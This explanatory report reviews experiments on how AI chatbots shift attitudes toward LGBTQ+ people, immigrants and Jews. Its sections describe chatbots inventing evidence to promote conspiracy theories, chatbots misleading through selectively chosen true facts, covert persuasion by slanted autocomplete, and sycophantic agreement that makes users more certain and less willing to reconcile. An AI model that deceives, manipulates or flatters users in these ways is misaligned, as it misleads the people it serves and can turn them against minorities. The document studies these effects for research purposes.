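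If the effect on restroom access faded at the same rate, about 2.7 of the 6 points would remain after five weeks. A study of this size could easily miss a change that small. Newer models might do better, since they have outperformed a campaign video on immigration.

### Immigrants and Jews

Two experiments on other minorities used better comparison conversations than Crabtree and colleagues' study did, and some of the effect seems to have lasted at least a month in both.

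In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to talk to an AI about immigration or have a similarly structured conversation about smartphones. The conversation about immigration slightly reduced prejudice (d = −0.12) and slightly increased support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14). Five weeks later, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. The experiment took place during the 2024 US election campaign, when immigration was a major issue.

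The immediate reduction in prejudice is almost exactly as large as the rise in warmth towards transgender people in Crabtree and colleagues' study, and it seems to have faded less. If the standard deviation was around 25 points, a d of 0.12 would be 3 points, so most of the effect would have remained. Human canvassers may not do much better on this subject. A 2019 brief by the California Immigrant Policy Center's *Deep Canvass, Deep Change* project reports that conversations with canvassers measurably reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants in 5% of voters.

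Costello and colleagues also looked at which parts of the conversations predicted a change. The strongest predictor was a common sequence in which the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI told them about a particular immigrant. Exchanges in which the AI only gave information did not predict a change. These findings are only associations, because the researchers did not randomise the stories.

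Facts worked better against conspiracy theories. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to debunk it. A second group talked to the chatbot about working from home, and a third only read a statement calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory.

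The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points out of 100 compared with the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the statement. People who read the statement also knew that the researchers disapproved of their belief, so the statement should have worked about as well as the debunking conversation if participants had only been trying to please the researchers.

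However, people's feelings about Jews hardly changed. Debunking raised favourability by less than one point on average compared with the conversation about working from home, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was partly because most of the believers didn't say they disliked Jews. Only 266 of them had rated Jews below 50 out of 100, and in this group debunking raised favourability by 7.3 points.

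How much of this lasted is less certain. When 896 people returned after about five weeks, Rabb and colleagues estimated that about half of the effect on both belief and favourability had persisted, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups confirmed a lasting effect on belief. It found no significant effect on favourability among the 266, but could have missed one with so few people.

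These results suggest that a chatbot could correct a false belief about transgender people, such as that they are a terrorist threat, without making most people like them more. The effect was largest among people who already disliked the group. These people may be the most likely to discriminate, so an average effect close to zero could hide a useful change among them. But Rabb and colleagues found that debunking reduced belief less among the most antisemitic participants.

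### Why some effects fade faster

In the last experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, 1,104 Democrats either talked to a chatbot playing a Republican or discussed cats and dogs. The chatbot's effect on warmth towards Republicans fell from d = 0.46 straight after the conversation to 0.05 a week later. Crabtree and colleagues also found that effects faded, but their study had no proper comparison conversation. This experiment had one, so the fading they found can't simply be put down to the lack of one.

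The conversations with longer-lasting effects differed in many ways. The Miami canvassers drew on voters' own memories of being judged unfairly, Costello and colleagues' chatbot told stories about immigrants, and Rabb and colleagues' chatbot argued against a belief that each person had described in their own words. All three may have made people think harder than a general case for fairness would. Short exercises don't reliably do the same. *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion* tested brief versions of recalling discrimination and taking another person's perspective, without AI, and its two survey experiments had mixed results.

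A conversation can also influence what people do next, even if the warmth soon fades. In another experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues gave 1,069 people a choice between talking to a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and spending that time thinking about their own death. 67% of those who had just discussed immigration with a chatbot playing such a supporter chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. Participants had to do what they chose, so this is better evidence about behaviour than a question about petitions. But agreeing to a short conversation is very different from treating someone fairly as an employer or a parent.

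### Gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and other countries

None of these chatbot experiments measured attitudes to gay, lesbian or bisexual people, and the results for transgender people may not carry over. Many Americans have gay friends or relatives and have held a view on same-sex marriage for years, so a single conversation might change their views less. LaCour and Green's paper can't serve as a human benchmark because its data were fabricated.

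Research on meeting LGBT people in person gives a rough idea of what to expect. *Assessing the Effects of a Real-Life Contact Intervention on Prejudice* measured negativity towards LGBT people three times on a 100-point scale. In the intervention group, the average fell from 22.8 to 20.0 and then returned to 22.3. In the control group, it rose from 23.2 at the first measurement to 26.2 at the last. The participants were already fairly accepting, which left little room for improvement. The effect seems to have vanished if we look only at the intervention group, but the control group's rise suggests that the intervention may have prevented some increase in negativity.

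Most of the evidence also comes from the United States. Crabtree, Costello, Rabb, Lira Luttges and their colleagues all studied US adults, and Chen and colleagues asked about US policies. Research has begun elsewhere. For example, *GroupEnvoy* (2026), a Japanese-funded project, built a chatbot to speak for members of another group. A chatbot that appeals to equal rights might have much less effect in a country where gay relationships are illegal or most people consider them sinful.

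In every experiment described here on transgender people, immigrants or Jews, the chatbot argued for accepting the minority or against a hostile belief about it, so the results can't show whether a chatbot that argued for rejecting transgender people would change opinions as much.

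## Whether chatbots persuade as well towards hostility

No published experiment seems to have used a chatbot to make people less accepting of LGBTQ+ people. Newer work on other minorities has also aimed to increase acceptance. For example, *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) and *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) tried to improve attitudes towards immigrants.

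The main obstacle to testing whether chatbots can make people more hostile is ethical. Crabtree and colleagues defend research on persuading people to be more inclusive as "normatively justified", and few researchers would say the same about making people more hostile. Participants can agree to let a chatbot try to change their own views, but they can't agree on behalf of the gay colleagues or transgender relatives who would be affected. Researchers who mislead participants normally tell them afterwards and can correct any false claims then, but a new feeling of distaste would be harder to correct.

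The problem is smaller where mainstream opinion is divided. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for transgender people's access to restrooms, and many voters already hold the opposite view. Nobody seems to have tested a chatbot that argues for that view either. The best available evidence comes from three studies in which chatbots argued both sides of other issues.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

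In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory.

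The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate arguments. The fourth tested newer models with their normal safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

| Chatbot | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
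|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. This comparison assumes that people's beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same, because no group had a neutral conversation. The random assignment shows only that belief ended up about 25 points higher among people whose chatbot promoted a theory than among those whose chatbot debunked one. In earlier experiments of this kind, people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs, which supports the assumption.

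Large changes in belief were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that true claims may be more likely than false ones to change people's minds completely. But the average starting point was 55, so belief had slightly more room to fall than to rise, which could explain some of the difference.

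People also seemed to like the misleading chatbot better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot. They found it more informative, less adversarial and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after talking to either chatbot, but slightly more after the misleading one. The ratings in the second experiment were similar. Participants may have preferred the misleading chatbot because they already half believed the theory, so it was partly agreeing with them. However, the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments favours the debunking chatbot, and the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

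Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then received a correction. They read that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

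These corrections came within minutes, and the second chatbot had a transcript of everything the first had written. Someone in Maureen's position would have neither advantage. If a chatbot misled her about transgender children, nobody would know that she needed a correction or which claims to correct.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote the theories by about two thirds, but hardly affected its ability to debunk them. The drop had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it argued for the theory, but less persuasively than before.

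Even without such an instruction, GPT-5.2, a newer model, usually argued against the theory when it was supposed to promote it. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of these conversations, compared with 88% to 97% for the other three models. Belief among people assigned to this version fell by 14 points.

### Arguing against a benefit for immigrants

Most conspiracy theories are false, whereas many disputes about minorities are about policy. In their second experiment, run in November 2025 with 6,157 people, Chen, Kalla and Le tested persuasion in both directions on two policies: lower college fees for undocumented immigrants and a higher minimum wage. The chatbot always argued against the person's existing view. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with people who watched an unrelated video.

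| Model | For lower fees | Against lower fees | For a higher wage | Against a higher wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 |

All four models made supporters of a benefit for an unpopular minority less supportive of it. The effects of 5 to 9 points are about as large as the 6-point effect an older version of Claude had when it argued for restroom access. However, the Claude figure covers all participants, while the 5 to 9 points cover only people who had supported the benefit. This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can turn people against a policy that helps a minority.

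Arguments for lower fees worked two to five times as well as arguments against them. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the models were more persuasive when arguing for the more liberal position. This holds for both fees and the minimum wage when measured in percentage points, but the minimum wage result reverses on the full five-point scale. On that scale, arguments against a higher minimum wage moved average opinion by 0.56 to 0.70 points, and arguments for it by 0.32 to 0.52. The models therefore don't seem to be better at arguing for liberal positions in general.

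The gap on college fees could also come from differences between the participants rather than between the arguments. The researchers could not randomly assign who supported the policy, so each argument had a different audience. Supporters may have thought or cared more about the subject than opponents did. To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit people with no firm view and randomly assign each person to arguments for or against the policy.

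### Arguing that feminism has gone too far

The third study's subject is closer to LGBTQ+ issues. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbot to maintain one of the two positions or gave it none, but never told it to persuade anyone. A comparison group recorded their views without talking to an AI.

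The chatbot that held that feminism had gone too far moved people 0.38 points toward that view, and the one that held the opposite view moved them 0.96 points the other way. On a 100-point scale, these shifts would be about 4 and 10 points.

The transcripts suggest that GPT-4o argued poorly when assigned the position that feminism had gone too far. It hedged in 89% of those conversations and changed the subject in 55%, both much more often than when it argued the opposite. When users disagreed, it addressed their reasons 24.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. GPT-4o also moved people towards "not far enough" when it had no assigned position, so arguing "too far" may have gone against its default leaning. Frantzi and colleagues add that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far".

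A chatbot that had to argue against acceptance of transgender people might make a similarly weak case. But OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and a model with different leanings, or one that a company trained to argue that side, might be much more persuasive.

### Does it work equally well in both directions?

Chatbots change opinions largely by making many relevant claims, and people are bad at noticing which of these are false. If a chatbot can produce claims against a minority as readily as claims in its favour, it should be about as good at making people hostile as at making them accepting. The conspiracy experiments strongly support this reasoning. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes another experiment, in which people moved towards the chatbot's politics even when these differed from their own. For example, Republicans who talked to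 a liberal chatbot gave more of a budget to education and welfare.

The argument depends on the chatbot taking the hostile side. GPT-5.2 usually wouldn't promote a conspiracy theory, but in nearly 5,000 conversations in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment, only one chatbot declined to persuade the user, and it discussed both sides instead. Models may be more likely to refuse to argue for a plainly false claim than for a policy that is merely unwelcome to a minority. If so, a chatbot might refuse to argue that gay people are dangerous but still argue against letting them adopt.

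Settled moral views are a bigger difficulty. Costello and colleagues excluded people who were sure about their theory, so their results are weak evidence about someone who has supported a gay sibling for 20 years. There is some evidence that chatbots can change firmer opinions. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. But the debaters had picked those policies because they expected to argue them well. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, researchers were impressed that ChatGPT could shift "even strongly held beliefs", but doubted that a single conversation would change people who cling to false ones.

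Many people also think open prejudice is wrong, or fear being judged for it. This could make a hostile chatbot less persuasive, or make people less willing to admit that it had persuaded them. Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment shows that public and private views can differ. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, each raised that share by about 9 points. Neither rise was statistically significant, although both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale.

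The researchers think people are careful about what they post because sharing something false could damage their reputation. People who came to think worse of gay couples might be just as careful about posting that view, at least where their friends would object. But a landlord can turn down a gay couple without posting anything. In a congregation or country where most people disapprove of gay relationships, social pressure would push people in the same direction as the chatbot's argument.

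Finally, a person can oppose a policy without disliking the people it affects. Chen, Kalla and Le asked participants beforehand how favourably they viewed undocumented immigrants, but afterwards measured only their views on the two policies, so we don't know whether people who turned against lower fees also came to view immigrants less favourably. Other evidence suggests that many would not. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a chatbot moderated people's views on US support for Ukraine for at least a month, but had little effect on most measures of hostility towards the other political side. Similarly, debunking antisemitic conspiracy theories hardly changed most believers' feelings about Jews.

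The distinction is less reassuring when the policy itself excludes people. A voter who backs a ban on transgender women using women's toilets affects their lives whether or not the voter dislikes them. A chatbot could probably increase opposition to some LGBTQ+ rights, especially among people who are unsure, because chatbots have already done this on immigration. It is much less certain that one could make people feel contempt or disgust, since none of these experiments tested this.

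### Misleading with true facts

A chatbot can mislead people without lying. Even when GPT-4o could use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where standard GPT-4o's arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as in the other conversations. The researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy, and some of these conversations probably still contained false claims, but the result suggests that the chatbot didn't need false claims to persuade people.

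Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. It is easy to do with a minority because the group is small and many people know few of its members. Suppose a town has 1,000 members of a minority and 99,000 other residents. In one year, the courts convict 10 people from the minority and 990 of the others, so the rate is 1% in both groups. A chatbot that described all 10 cases and none of the 990 would make the minority seem dangerous, even though a fact-checker checking each statement would find no errors.

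Leaving out an explanation can have a similar effect, for example if an answer mentions transgender people's higher rates of depression but not stigma. A chatbot can also put two true statements side by side and let the reader infer a connection. Selective answers can mislead people towards acceptance too. An answer to a parent about gender-affirming care would do this if it gave the satisfaction rates but left out the Cass Review.

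The remedy is usually a comparison or some context. If Maureen asked whether her child's classmates were at risk in the toilets, a chatbot could tell her just about a real assault, or it could also tell her how rare such assaults are. Both answers would be accurate, but the second would give her a much better idea of the risk.

Telling a chatbot to be accurate would therefore probably protect people less well from hostility than it did from conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues' fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false, so a chatbot arguing for them often weakened its case by sticking to the facts. Sticking to the facts would be much less of a hindrance to a chatbot arguing that gay relationships are immoral.

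## Influence that nobody intended

In most experiments so far, researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. Outside experiments, people more often ask chatbots for help with an email, an explanation of something they have heard about, or a second opinion on a family argument. A chatbot can still influence them by suggesting slanted wording or agreeing with what they already think. Researchers who study this usually exaggerate the slant or the agreement to make any effect large enough to measure, so ordinary products may have weaker effects.

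### Finishing people's sentences

Many email programs and word processors suggest how to finish a sentence. Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested whether slanted suggestions change what writers think, and published their results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

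People who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. That is roughly 12 points out of 100, about the same effect as many of the chatbots designed to persuade. Reading the list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions never accepted one, but their opinions still shifted toward the AI's position. They weren't a random group, since they had chosen to ignore the suggestions. But people who reject arguments for testing are, if anything, more likely to oppose it, so this choice probably doesn't explain the shift.

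In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while people who wrote without help did not. Telling participants that the suggestions were biased, either beforehand or immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Most participants denied that the AI had influenced them, and according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

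The researchers don't know why the suggestions shifted people's opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards, which would best explain the shift among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

Maureen might use a tool like this to write to her child's head teacher. If it kept suggesting reasons why the toilet rule was sensible, she could delete every suggestion and still object to the rule less. But an ordinary email program's suggestions may not favour one side so consistently, and the researchers measured only short-term effects.

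### Answers to ordinary questions

A slanted answer can also influence someone who only wanted information. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to learn about obscure political topics from a GPT-3.5 chatbot. One topic was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. The researchers made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral without telling participants. About 81% of people's first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of people asked for the chatbot's opinion. Participants sent about five messages on average.

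Fisher and colleagues compared the slanted chatbots with the neutral one eight times, covering both parties, both slants, and topics that either liberals or conservatives usually support. In five of these comparisons, people moved significantly towards the chatbot's side. In the other three they did not, possibly because they already largely agreed with it, as Republicans probably did with the conservative chatbot on conservative topics.

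On liberal topics, participants from both parties shifted in a liberal direction even after talking to the neutral chatbot. This is the result most relevant to unintended influence, because nobody had given that chatbot a side. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so their views may have shifted just because they learned what the topic was.

The budget task mentioned earlier was part of the same study. Participants played a mayor dividing money among four services and could revise their plan after discussing it with the chatbot. The table shows how the average share of the budget changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's.

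| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Only the last figure for Republicans could easily be due to chance. The chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations, such as safety for the conservative one and fairness for the liberal one. QueerAF's complaint about legal and medical framing also concerned emphasis.

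People who understand AI, or who notice a chatbot's slant, may still be influenced by it. About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them. People who said they knew more than most about AI were slightly less affected, but the evidence is weak because only one result was clearly significant, for Democrats on conservative topics. The researchers also describe adding AI knowledge to their analysis as a control variable, which would show whether knowledgeable people moved in a different direction overall, not whether the slant affected them less. Their analysis of noticing the bias has the same problem. The writing experiment is better evidence that awareness doesn't help much, because its researchers randomly chose who received a warning.

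### When the chatbot agrees

A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side instead of persuading them to take its own. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to an agreeable version and half to one that didn't automatically take their side. On seven-point scales, the group with the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers report these differences as 25% and 10%.

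The later version, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Petrova's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* (2026) adds that the agreeable chatbots rarely mentioned the other person's perspective, and that a warmer tone made no difference. People may not notice this agreement. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated agreeable and less agreeable chatbots as equally objective, perhaps because models often express their support in neutral, academic language.

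But these experiments compare an agreeable chatbot with one that often challenged people, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the challenges, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

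Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a better comparison to study political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In their first experiment, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, a version instructed to question them, or a version with no special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. The agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and people more certain of them. The challenging ones did the opposite.

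Chatbots given no special instructions are closest to what people ordinarily use. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of such chatbots on political attitudes. Evidence that a chatbot told to flatter people makes them more extreme therefore does not show that today's standard chatbots do.

In a third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the experiments on deliberate persuasion, where chatbots that made more factual claims usually changed opinions more. A chatbot that tells a parent their feelings are understandable is probably less of a problem than one that gives them only facts that support their side.

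### How a view can harden without changing direction

Suppose two people rate how wrong gay relationships are on a scale from 0 to 100, and one answers 70 and the other 30. After each talks to an agreeable chatbot, their ratings are 85 and 15. Both views have become more extreme, but the average is still 50 and neither person has changed sides. Researchers who looked only at the average, or only counted how many people switched sides, would miss this change.

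*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 83 students talked with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot opposed them, agreed with them or gave both sides. Of the students who faced the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their position, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots narrowly missed significance (the published counts give p ≈ 0.056), although a summary in the paper calls it significant.

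Song and colleagues counted people as changing position if they moved between agreeing, disagreeing and having no clear stance. Someone who agreed at first and agreed more strongly afterwards counted as unchanged. Their results are compatible with those of Rathje and colleagues, because an opposing chatbot can change more people's minds while an agreeing one makes others more extreme. A third of people changed position even after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. Many of them probably had no firm view beforehand, which makes this topic a poor guide to views that people hold strongly.

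A chatbot's agreement can also make people more certain without changing what they believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot is likely to agree whether a user suggests that films are getting longer or shorter. This agreement gives the user no information about film length, but they may treat it as evidence.

Imagine a mother who is 60% sure that her son's being gay is a phase, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. She assumes that a chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong. When it agrees, she should update her odds like this:

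new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if right ÷ chance of agreement if wrong) = 1.5 × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 mean she is now 75% sure. If she asks again in different words, gets the same answer and treats it as fresh evidence, she will be 86% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, she has learned nothing. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become more and more confident in this way.

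If the mother knew that the chatbot agreed with everyone, both chances would be equal and she would stay at 60%. Conlon and Schwardmann found signs that many people do allow for a chatbot's tendency to agree. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how much money to share with someone else or whether to support a public policy. They said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without a chatbot's advice. The ordinary chatbot gave them 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A more sycophantic version brought them together less, but did not push them further apart than people who had no advice.

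This is the best evidence against the idea that agreeable chatbots always entrench people's views. It contradicted the prediction of 82% of the experts, who had expected the advice to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people discount the flattery they expect but still learn from the facts and counterarguments. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users. However, most of the decisions were standard economics tasks, and people may be less willing to consider counterarguments when a decision involves their faith or their own child.

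### A user who arrives hostile

Some people already think badly of LGBTQ+ people when they open a chatbot. In *Dehumanization of LGBTQ+ Groups in Sexual Interactions with ChatGPT*, Leto, Vásquez and colleagues (2025) searched users' messages from sexual conversations with ChatGPT for dehumanisation, meaning language that treats people as less than fully human. They detected different kinds of dehumanisation using concept vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent an idea. They found harmful stereotypes, but many of the messages showed no sign of dehumanisation.

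This is evidence about the users' language, not about ChatGPT's effect on them. People use sexual conversations for role-play and erotica as well as advice, so their wording is a poor guide to how they would treat a colleague or a tenant. Some of the users may have been LGBTQ+ themselves.

A chatbot may push back somewhat when a user is openly hostile. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint tested several older models and found that heteronormative language, which treats being straight as the norm, could trigger safety mechanisms and lead to neutral or corrective replies. But users often express hostility more politely. A father might say that his daughter was selfish to bring her girlfriend to her grandmother's birthday, and ask whether he was right to send them home. His message might not trigger a safety mechanism, and a chatbot could easily sympathise with him.

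This father is much like the people who discussed their own conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. If the result applied to him, an agreeable chatbot would leave him surer that he was right and a little less willing to apologise than one that challenged him would. The researchers mostly studied relatively low-stakes conflicts, though, so the effect could be quite different in a family close to breaking apart. The daughter might also ask a chatbot about the argument, and its agreement could make her less willing to reconcile with him.

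A chatbot that challenges the father at first may not keep doing so. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 266 people to consider controversial topics, and most of the participants debated them with a chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. It moved further when the chatbot had personal information about them.

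The father could also look for a chatbot that agrees with him. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and challenging ones highly biased. A hostile user could therefore dismiss an accurate correction as biased and trust a one-sided answer.

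A chatbot that agrees with its users would presumably make accepting people more firmly accepting too. The average attitude might then hardly change, even if people who were already hostile became more certain and less willing to listen to a relative who disagreed.

### Weeks of use

Longer studies give only limited support for the idea that talking to a chatbot every day changes people more than a single conversation does. They show more clearly that people change how they feel about the chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

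Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, on topics the researchers chose where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as refusing to help someone or ending a friendship. People did not become more certain over the three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than those who used a neutral one, and no less willing to accept that they might be wrong.

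But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as close friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people. Even so, a parent who gets used to asking a chatbot may be less likely to ask the one relative who would tell them they are treating their child badly.

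*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with a chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. The participants' convictions stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or enjoyed thinking hard reported more change. Participants may have been unusually resistant to persuasion because the experiment encouraged them to look for mistakes in the chatbot's arguments.

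The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues is harder to dismiss. If covert persuasion had little effect over that time, an accidental slant would probably have even less. But none of these longer studies measured attitudes toward LGBTQ+ people.

Repetition may have more influence on quick judgments. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased. They may have changed their answers so often because they had no convictions about the faces.

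## From a changed opinion to exclusion or harassment

Most chatbot experiments measure only what people say after a conversation. Discrimination is behavior, and what people say about a group is a poor predictor of how they treat its members. The best evidence on how prejudice leads to exclusion comes from research on race, immigration and social media, much of it older than today's chatbots.

### How well attitudes predict behaviour

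In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no. The people who replied may not have been the ones who had served the couple, and LaPiere, who was white, was often with them, which may have made staff less likely to refuse. Still, it is much easier to refuse a hypothetical guest by letter than a polite customer in person.

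*Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) reports that, across studies, the average correlation between people's stated racial attitudes and racially discriminatory behaviour is 0.117. A correlation of 0 would mean that attitudes don't help predict behaviour, and 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly. Squaring 0.117 shows that stated attitudes account for only about 1.4% of the variation in behaviour.

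Suppose half of all landlords feel colder towards gay people than the other half, and half of all landlords would turn down a gay couple. With a correlation of 0.117 between feelings and behaviour, about 56% of the colder landlords would turn the couple down, compared with about 44% of the warmer ones. Knowing how a landlord feels would only slightly improve a guess about what they would do.

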